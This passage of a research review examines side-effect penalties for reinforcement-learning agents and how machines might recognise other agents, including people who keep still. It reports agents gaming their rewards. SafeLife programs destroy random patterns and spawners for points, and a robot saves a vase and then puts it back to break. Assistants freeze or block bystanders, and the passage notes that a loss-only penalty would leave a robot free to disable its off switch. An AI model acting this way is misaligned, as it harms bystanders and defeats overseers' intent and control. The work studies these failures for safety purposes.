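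The formula also rewards the machine for improving other agents' prospects. To penalise it only for harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the machine started. The machine then gets no extra reward for making others better off than they were at the start. Another version replaces the average with the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero, so the machine plans for the worst case.

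### What the penalty does when the list is right

In the main test, two programs share a small grid and each has to make a box, but there is only one key to the factory. Each program loses 1 point per step, and 100 points if it never gets the key. Both act at the same time. The first learns, while the second follows a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second program (α₂) | First program's reward | Second program's reward | What the first program does |
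|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second program use the key first |

The first program loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second program 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The first program loses another 8 points by waiting and saves the second 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. The two programs' total is −58 whether or not the first one waits.

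A second test gives each agent its own weight. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points each time somebody walks through it. The learning program crosses the garden when the owner's weight is 0 and walks round it when the weight is 1. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, because it counts the third agent's trespass as a loss of 200. The third agent then has to take the longer path too.

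In a third test, the learning program collects a package from a locked mail room and has to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may need the key later. At α₂ = 1, the program leaves it in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At α₂ = 5, it walks to a room that four of them can enter, and at α₂ = 25 it goes to the common area, which all five can use.

The fifth agent, called E, therefore gets the key only when the weight is high. If the designers had left E off the list, E would not have got the key at any weight, because the second room would serve everybody on the list and the program would gain nothing by taking the extra steps to the common area.

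These experiments do not test what happens when the list is wrong. For most of them, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents first and put their learned value functions into the formula, so the program was given information about who was there and what they wanted. The researchers suggest that designers might get this information for real settings by watching the environment, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not attempt it. They warn that if the information is wrong, people may believe that a machine protects others when it does not.

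Watching is also likely to miss the people who most need the protection. A month of recordings from an office would include the staff who pass every day, but probably not an electrician who comes twice a year. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) points out that practical limits on modelling make gaps in a machine's model of its surroundings inevitable. The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning, in programs that work out a whole plan in advance. For these programs, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act, so the planner also needs a description of the world that includes those agents.

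### A robot and a storeroom door

A small example shows how an error in the list affects the formula. Suppose a delivery robot in an office can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 7. An open storeroom door blocks the short route, so the robot has to push it shut, and the door has no handle on the inside. Anybody in the storeroom then has to wait for help and loses 8 points.

Let p be the probability that the robot's software gives to somebody being in the storeroom, and w the weight on that person's loss (α₂ in the formula). With α₁ and γ set to 1, the long route is worth 7 and the short route is worth

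10 − w × p × 8

With a weight of 1, the long route scores higher when 8p is more than 3, or p is more than 0.375. The formula for the decision threshold gives the same value, since a needless detour loses 3 points and trapping somebody is 5 points worse than making the detour, so the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or 0.375.

If nobody is on the list, p is 0 and the short route is worth 10 however large the weight, because the weight is multiplied by zero. This can happen if a camera misses somebody behind a shelf, if the software discards weak detections, or if the designers assumed that nobody uses the storeroom. More training only reinforces shutting the door, because the robot earns 10 each time, whether or not it traps someone.

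**A weight high enough for doubtful cases.** Suppose the software gives people behind shelves only a 0.05 probability of being people. To protect them, w has to exceed 3 ÷ (0.05 × 8), or 7.5. At a weight of 8, the short route is worth 6.8 and the robot takes the long one, but it also does so for every coat stand that the software rates at 0.05. If the rating is accurate, one storeroom in 20 has a person in it, and over 20 trips the robot gives up 60 points to save people 8. The higher weight also distorts decisions about people the robot has clearly identified, because the robot would take a detour that meant giving up as many as 64 points to spare someone a loss of 8, much as the program in the garden test bought a fence.

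Designers could instead set a hard cut-off, so that the robot ignores anything rated below 0.5 and treats anything above it as certainly a person. If the software rates a real person at 0.4, the robot then counts nobody and takes the short route. With the 0.4 left in the formula, the short route would have been worth 6.8 and the robot would have gone round. For one person the difference is slight, but the cut-off discards the same amount for each further person, so with five people rated at 0.4 the robot ignores a total expected loss of 16 points.

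Without a cut-off, small probabilities add up across many doubtful objects. If the storeroom holds twenty objects, each with a 0.05 probability of being an agent, the penalty is 20 × 0.05 × 8, or 8 points, even at a weight of 1. The short route is then worth 2, so the robot makes the detour. Eight such objects would be enough to make it do so.

Whether that last result is a mistake depends on whether the ratings are accurate. If 0.05 is accurate, a room with 20 such objects contains one person on average, and the detour is right. But if the objects are all coat stands in a dim cloakroom, and only one in 1,000 such shapes is really a person, the expected loss is 0.16 points instead of 8. The software has made the same error for all 20 objects, and the formula adds the errors together.

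The worst-case version of the penalty has these problems too. It adds the full 8 points if the probability that something is an agent is above zero, and nothing if it is exactly zero. A coat stand with a one-in-a-million probability of being an agent therefore forces the detour.

Letting the robot check would help more. Suppose it loses half a point by looking round the door, and looking always gives the right answer. With a weight of 1, looking is then the best choice whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.83. At 0.4, looking scores 8.3 on average, compared with 7 for the long route and 6.8 for the short one. In the cloakroom, the robot would look, find 20 coat stands and still earn 9.5. But under the formula, it has no reason to look when p is 0.

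Doubtful cases cause so much trouble here partly because the detour loses the machine many points compared with the harm it prevents. In the key test, returning the key lost 1 point and saved 90, so at a weight of 1 it would be worth doing even if there were only a 1.2 per cent chance that another agent needed the key. A machine with a poor list of agents can therefore still be relied on for courtesies that take almost nothing off its score.

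### Penalties that need no list

Two other penalties leave out other agents. They apply to changes in what the machine itself could do later, on the theory that a machine that keeps its own options open will avoid doing much lasting damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from R(x; y), a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the machine can get from state x to state y. It is 0 if the machine cannot get there, and in the discounted version each step on the way reduces it slightly. They compare the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the one that would have resulted if the machine had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

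penalty = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The machine's total reward is its task reward minus β times this penalty, where β is a weight. Gains in reachability count for nothing.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces reachability with a set of extra reward functions that the machine is not actually pursuing. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most the machine could collect from then on if it took action a in state s. The penalty compares that with doing nothing:

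penalty = sum over the extra rewards of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

The designers divide this by the total the machine could collect if it did nothing, multiply by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward. The extra rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, though five were enough in one test.

In one test, a person paces back and forth across the robot's path, and the robot removes the person from the grid if it bumps into them. A program trained only to reach its goal walked into the person. Programs trained with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation went around the person, although their rewards included no term for people. Once the person is removed, the robot can no longer bring about any state that includes them, and this changes what it could collect under the random rewards.

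The same would be true of a pacing toy, so the robot does not have to classify the person correctly, but it does have to detect that something is there. Turner and colleagues gave their program the whole grid, including the person's position. For a robot whose camera misses the person, the states with and without them are the same, so removing them adds no penalty.

A penalty of this kind can work against a bystander. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. When they used the starting state as the baseline, robots with either penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible and the penalties counted that as damage. The robots lost this incentive when the baseline was instead what would have happened if they had done nothing.

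### The same door without a list

These penalties protect a person in the storeroom only if shutting the door also limits the robot. Suppose the robot can stand in any of 50 places, 10 of them in the storeroom, and the door can be open or shut. That makes 100 states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start.

If the robot has no arm, it can push the door shut but never open it again. Afterwards it can reach only the 40 states in which it is outside and the door is shut. It has lost 60 of the 100 states, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.6 × β, and the robot takes the long route when β is more than 5. It does this even if its camera has missed the person completely, which no weight in the list-based formula could achieve, but it also does it when the storeroom is empty.

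If the robot has an arm and can pull the door open from the corridor, it can still reach all 100 states. Without discounting, the penalty is zero, and the robot takes the short route at any β. If each step reduces reachability by 1 per cent and reopening the door takes one step, the penalty is at most 0.01, and β would have to exceed 300 to stop the robot taking that route. The person in the storeroom is still stuck. Adding their position to the state does not help, because the penalty depends only on what the robot could do, and it could still let them out.

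Attainable utility preservation has the same gap. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 for a goal worth 1 point, equivalent to 6.7 for a goal worth 10. With their discount factor of 0.996, a one-step delay in reopening the door reduces what the robot could collect by at most 0.4 per cent. The penalty is then about 0.03 points, while the robot saves 3 points by taking the short route.

The absolute value in the formula causes another problem. If somebody is already shut in, and opening the door would let the robot into places it could not otherwise reach, attainable utility preservation penalises the robot for letting them out. Relative reachability doesn't, because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains as well because a robot can disable its own off switch without penalty if only losses count. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can stop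 a machine from making improvements.

Designers could make the penalty cover the person by adding an extra reward for when that person can leave the room, but this amounts to putting the person back on a list. Newer work, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), still measures what the machine itself could achieve. That paper restates attainable utility preservation with extra rewards that the designer supplies.

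In a later version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their formula, which counts other agents' abilities, with one modelled on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which scores how well the machine itself could do the next agent's task. In the test, several agents use a kitchen in turn, and a careless one leaves the fridge open and spoils the food. The two methods behaved identically and avoided spoiling the food when both agents had the same abilities, but the formula that counts others' abilities was sometimes better at avoiding harm when the next agent's abilities were different. The robot with an arm and the person behind a door with no handle are an extreme case of such a difference.

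### Helping one person at another's expense

A machine can also harm an uncounted person by increasing someone else's options. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants to help a user while a bystander moved around the same small grid. Without knowing the user's goal, the assistant tried to raise the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions determine where they end up. For example, a person in a locked room has more empowerment with a key than without one.

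The first experiments used four hand-made grids and four ways of measuring the user's influence. All four raised the user's influence and lowered the bystander's. In one grid, the assistant blocked a corridor with a box. The two people were not competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once and each earned their own reward.

In a later version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They compared two objectives that left out the bystander. One was to raise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

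| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Chance cannot explain the 96 per cent rate, but the rates of 27 to 61 per cent are hard to interpret because they come from a comparison with a random assistant. If any shortfall counts, however small, an assistant with no tendency either way would fall short in up to half of the layouts. The lower rates therefore show that bystanders often lose out, but not that they normally do so when the objective leaves them out.

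Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant in those layouts froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other objective gave the assistant less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the recorded runs, in which the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Neither objective represents the bystander as someone with aims. Whether a machine could learn from movement alone that a bystander has aims is a separate problem.

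The assistant sometimes interfered less directly. Some assistants that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could have moved the box from anywhere left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues did not test relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, but the definitions of these penalties suggest that they would miss much of the harm. An assistant that can move any box can undo any blockage, so it loses almost none of its own options by creating one. Freezing somebody for three steps leaves every state within the assistant's reach. When inaction is the baseline, neither penalty applies to leaving a trapped person where they are, because that is the same as doing nothing. The penalties would work best on the weakest assistants, because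 these cannot pull a box back out of a corner.

Adding the bystander to the objective helped more. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward and the user significantly less.

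The sum gave the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues found no objective way to choose better weights. They used simulated people with fixed habits on a tiny grid, so the size of the trade-off may differ in a home or a hospital. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic.

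## Noise and objects mistaken for agents, and tests that tell them apart

A machine that protects other agents' options has to decide which things around it are agents. People make this decision quickly and often see agents where there are none. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The others saw living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Many described two men fighting over a woman.

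The film is weak evidence that people see aims in noise, because the researchers had moved cardboard shapes to act out a chase and a fight. They also showed it backwards to 44 other students, which was a closer test because nobody had planned the reversed movements as a story. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One student described a prisoner and his executioner, and another described parents arguing over a child. Viewers may therefore agree that a shape has aims but disagree about what they are.

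A machine can also mishandle random movement without attributing goals to anything. The side-effect penalties tested so far have no category for agents, so they can't distinguish a person's actions from chance or damage.

### Random patterns in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of grid worlds for testing whether programs avoid needless damage. The grids follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The program moves around and adds or removes living cells. It earns 3 points for each one it adds in a marked place, 1 point for each unwanted red one it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit.

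The program earns nothing from green patterns on the grid but can easily destroy them by accident. Some levels also contain spawners, which create living neighbours at random at every step. The resulting yellow patterns grow back if the program disturbs them.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some programs with a simple side-effect penalty. A program lost a fixed amount of reward whenever a cell changed from its starting state and got the same amount back if it restored the cell. To measure the damage, the researchers compared how the grid changed after the program's run with how it would have changed if the program had never acted. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means the largest possible difference.

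In levels without spawners, the penalty worked as intended, though at the expense of the task. These are averages over 100 levels, each played 10 times:

| Penalty per cell | Adding cells: task done | Adding cells: damage to green | Removing cells: task done | Removing cells: damage to green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
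| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Spawners changed this. The yellow patterns are random, so they score about 0.1 even if the program never touches them.

| Penalty per cell | Adding: task done | Adding: green | Adding: yellow | Removing: task done | Removing: green | Removing: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
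| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the removal levels, a penalty of 0.5 raised the damage to the random patterns from the background level to 0.91. The average run also grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a change from the starting state, so the program gained by destroying it. Clearing 30 cells filled by a spawner would have earned 15 points, as much as removing 15 red cells. Wainwright and Eckersley found that in an otherwise empty area the program would destroy the spawners themselves.

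A heavier penalty did not solve this. At a penalty of 1.5, the program left the yellow patterns alone in the removal levels only because it had almost stopped doing anything. In the levels where the task was to add cells, it left them alone under weaker penalties. The difference may be that a program trained to remove red cells had already learned how to clear yellow ones.

In another set of levels, the program only had to reach the exit, and it could cross either a fragile green pattern or a random yellow one that would grow back. A careful program would cross the yellow pattern.

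| Penalty per cell | Levels completed | Damage to green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

Even a small penalty almost always kept the program from reaching the exit, and it did not protect the green pattern. The program had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so a better program would probably have reached the exit more often.

SafeLife's penalty counts changed cells rather than measuring anyone's options, so these results do not show how an option-preserving penalty would treat noise. Wainwright and Eckersley expected penalties based on reachability to work poorly too, because a random world almost never returns to the same state. A patch of 20 cells that randomly switch on and off has more than a million arrangements, and a machine cannot choose which one occurs.

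### Two conveyor belts

In the sushi world of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, some penalties make a robot take a customer's dish off a conveyor belt. In a companion environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the robot for taking it off. The customer eating the dish and the vase breaking are both irreversible, but the designers want the robot to prevent only the breakage.

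The robot's behaviour depended on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the present one. These results are for relative reachability, in the version that counts how many steps a state takes to reach:

| Baseline | Dish that a customer will eat | Vase that will break |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the dish away | Saves the vase |
| What would have happened if the robot had never acted | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
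| What would have happened without the robot's last action | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

A penalty for changing the starting state favours keeping everything as it was, which is right for the vase and wrong for the dish. On the sushi task, where a score of 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8 and a robot with this penalty scored 0. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted, the vase breaks in the comparison world, so the robot collects its reward for saving the vase and then undoes the rescue to avoid the penalty.

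Comparing only with the robot's last action avoids both faults, although the penalty cannot distinguish a customer from an accident. The robot saves the vase because the designers attached a reward to saving it. Without that reward, this baseline would give the robot no reason to touch either object. The baseline also depends on a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes and the coffee spills anyway, so the penalty would not discourage the car from spilling a passenger's coffee.

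The belts follow a fixed rule, so these experiments do not test random movement. If designers want a machine to treat a customer's meal differently from a breakage, they have to give it a way to recognise the customer.

### Comparing a rule with a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed recognising agents by how well different explanations predict their behaviour. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent chooses whatever brings it closer to a goal. The method works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each explanation and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

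P(agent) = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour if the thing is an agent, and D is its probability if the thing is a device.

A and D are each averaged over many explanations, not taken from a single hand-picked one. An explanation flexible enough to fit anything therefore gains little, because it spreads its probability over many possible behaviours.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The odds below are calculated from the published probabilities.

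| What the triangle did | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Followed the walls | Over 30 million to 1 for a device |
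| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The method did well on the clear cases, but its result for random movement was much less certain than for circling. After 100 random steps, the triangle still had an 8 per cent probability of being an agent, because neither explanation predicts random movement well. A machine that protected options in proportion to this probability would give some protection to each source of noise, and that protection would add up. In the earlier storeroom door example, five such random movers would be enough to make the robot take the long route.

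The odds for switching balloons depend on allowing for a change of mind; without that, the same path favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. Software that assumes one fixed goal could mistake a person for a device if they start towards a shop, realise they forgot their wallet and turn back.

People also circle and follow walls. A runner may do laps of a small park, and a blind person may follow a wall to find a door. Their behaviour has a purpose, but a simple rule predicts their path better than any goal on the software's list. Orseau and colleagues describe the method's result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge as well as on the object.

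### Five steps across a floor

A smaller calculation shows how much the verdict depends on the alternatives considered. Suppose a robot watches a shape for five steps. If the shape is an agent, it wants to reach one of ten places, each equally likely, and it steps in the right direction with probability 0.9. If it is an object, it moves at random in one of four directions, each with probability 0.25.

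The shape moves five steps straight towards one of the ten places. An agent would do this with probability 1/10 × 0.9⁵, or 0.059, and a randomly moving object with probability 0.25⁵, or 0.00098. The movement is therefore about 60 times more likely if the shape is an agent. If 1 per cent of shapes in the building are agents, the odds that this one is an agent rise from 1:99 to about 60:99, a probability of 38 per cent.

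But some objects, such as a pushed trolley, tend to keep moving in the same direction. If the trolley's first step is equally likely to be in any of four directions, and each later step continues the same way with probability 0.9, it will move five steps in a given direction with probability 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or 0.164. The same five steps now favour an object by nearly three to one. Elaine Herzberg crossed North Mill Avenue at a steady pace, so on this evidence alone she would have looked more like a rolling trolley than a person.

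### People who keep still

Suppose the shape doesn't move for five steps. A box on the floor will stay still with a probability close to 1. An agent in this model stays still only if it is already where it wants to be and makes no mistake at any step, so the probability is again 1/10 × 0.9⁵, or 0.059. Standing still therefore favours an object by about 17 to 1, and the 1 per cent chance that the shape is an agent falls to 0.06 per cent.

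This can remove protection that a person had before the robot started watching. If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability that the shape is a person exceeds about 0.1 per cent. That probability was above the threshold at the start and is below it after five motionless steps. The shape may be a box, or it may be someone waiting for a lift, asleep or unconscious. Orseau and colleagues did not test this case, because their triangle could only move up, down, left or right and could not stay still.

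The people who fail such a test are often those who most need protection. The woman whose hair a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in was asleep, and the woman under the Cruise taxi could not get up. Animals can fail it too, as when a hedgehog curls up in front of a mower and becomes harder to recognise as an agent.

Part of the fault is in the model of people, in which agents head for one place at a time and almost never rest. Real people spend much of their time standing, sitting or lying down. Suppose that half of the people in the building stay still for any given five steps. An object is then only twice as likely as a person to stay still that long, so the probability that it is a person falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, still five times the threshold.

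Keeping a record of what the shape did earlier also helps. If it had walked five steps before it stopped, the robot would have given it a 38 per cent chance of being an agent. With the stricter ratio of 17 to 1, five motionless steps would reduce that only to about 3.5 per cent. If the software loses track of the person and starts again with a new object, the probability falls to 0.06 per cent. Cruise's taxi had tracked the woman as a pedestrian but lost track of her about two seconds before it hit her.

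### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Watching something cannot fully show whether it acts for a reason or just happens to do the right thing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The paper uses the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make the most profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

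The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30.

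The experimenter then changes one thing at a time. If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that knows this should go left. If the cheese is still mostly on the right but the ice now sends the mouse the opposite way from the one it chooses three times in four, it should also try to go left. A toy that always rolled right would match the mouse at first but would not respond to either change.

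The test can also separate what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse stands. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to be on the right only because the cheese was there. This information would help in designing a penalty that protects others' options, since the penalty has to be based on the options that matter to them.

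Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. A delivery robot running such a program could look purposeful and still not count as an agent.

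### Why a machine cannot run the test on strangers

To test whether something is a person or an object, a robot would have to change how the world responds to it and see whether it changed course. To find out whether a pedestrian is heading for a bus stop, for example, the robot might have to move the stop. The pedestrian would also have to know about the move. Otherwise they would keep walking towards the old stop and could be mistaken for an object. A sleeping or unconscious person would fail the test for the same reason.

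One trial is rarely enough either. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the mouse learns about each change over repeated attempts, and the experimenter measures its behaviour once it has settled. Strictly, this would take infinitely many attempts. To guarantee that the method finds every decision and goal correctly, they also assume that agents always choose the best available action and break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. A car approaching someone at a crosswalk can't meet these conditions, and trying to would mean interfering with the person it is supposed to leave alone.

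The experimenter also has to choose the variables beforehand. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) states this condition as "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". A robot that has not detected a person has no variable for that person's movements. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, said in a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about the work that its main value was in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant".

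A robot could still learn something from changes that it did not cause. When people read a sign that a lift is broken, those who wanted to go upstairs turn towards the stairs, but a trolley rolling towards the lift does not. The robot could also easily tell people about a change by speaking. If it announced that a corridor was closed and something turned round, that would be strong evidence of an agent. A lack of response would be only weak evidence of an object, because a person might be deaf, distracted or unable to understand the language.

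Software agents can question the people they deal with, but in the security exercises of 2026 this would not necessarily have shown whether a project's maintainer was real. A well-written fictional character would also object to malicious code and change its mind when given new information, so it might pass the causal test even though there was no real person for the agent to harm.

### Looking inside

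Some definitions depend on how a system works internally rather than on its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether a system's internal states can be consistently read as beliefs that it uses to solve a decision problem it can only partly observe. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, this approach ignores how the system came into being. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation, so a definition based on this approach need not exclude someone merely because they cannot move.

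*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by what they do with information. A simple on-off thermostat reacts to its input and keeps no memory. Other systems have internal states that affect their response, but their rules never change. Systems in the highest class change their own rules as a result of their past activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems in this class can be agents, though being in the class does not prove that a system is an agent.

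Some researchers distinguish agency, the capacity to act, from behaviour, which may or may not reveal it. On this view, a brain keeps its agency even when the body cannot carry out what the brain intends. A paralysed person is therefore no less an agent, although a test based on movement would classify them as an object.

A robot on the street could not apply either definition. It would need detailed access to a stranger's brain, or at least a long record of how the stranger responds to known inputs, and it would need to know where the system begins and ends. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted formal way to pick out entities even in the simple mathematical worlds he studied. He notes that many methods fail when things collide, appear or disappear. Road software faces a practical version of this problem when a car hits a pedestrian and carries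 them along.

### Protecting people who do not look purposeful

Even an accurate test of agency may be the wrong basis for protection. Software that classified an unconscious man on a pavement as not pursuing a goal would be correct, but a cleaning robot should still not drive over him, because he is a person whether or not he is moving.

Defenders of option-preserving penalties can partly answer this objection. Sleeping people and most unconscious people will wake up, and the penalty can count what they will be able to do then. A robot that shuts a sleeping man in a storeroom still takes away his option of leaving in the morning. This answer works less well for a dying patient or a newborn baby, who can achieve little by their own actions. A penalty that measured only lost options might penalise harm to either of them very lightly. To protect them, the machine needs a rule against injury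 that does not depend on what they could have done.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an object can pass the test without deserving protection. A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger heads for a goal and goes around obstacles, but blocking it harms it much less than blocking a person harms the person, if it harms the vacuum cleaner at all. Kagan and colleagues say that two systems with the same informational properties should get the same description, but that this does not make them morally equivalent.

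Purposeful movement can help to identify people whom software fails to recognise by appearance. A detector may not recognise a child in an unusual costume or a woman pushing a bicycle at night, but either may still be moving in a way that suggests a goal. Movement can also help to detect animals, which software trained only on human shapes will not label as people.

Designers can let purposeful movement raise the probability that something needs care without letting stillness lower it. In the earlier example, the probability for a motionless shape would stay at 1 per cent, so the robot would keep stopping for it. If 1 in 100 motionless shapes is a person, the robot makes 99 needless stops for each person it spares, which is worthwhile when missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

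In a warehouse where only one motionless shape in 10,000 is a person, the robot would make 9,999 needless stops for each person if it stopped for every such shape. This is too many by the same reckoning, so it would need better evidence from a shape's appearance to tell people from boxes. Designers would then have to train the detector on images of people sitting, lying down or partly covered, as well as standing.
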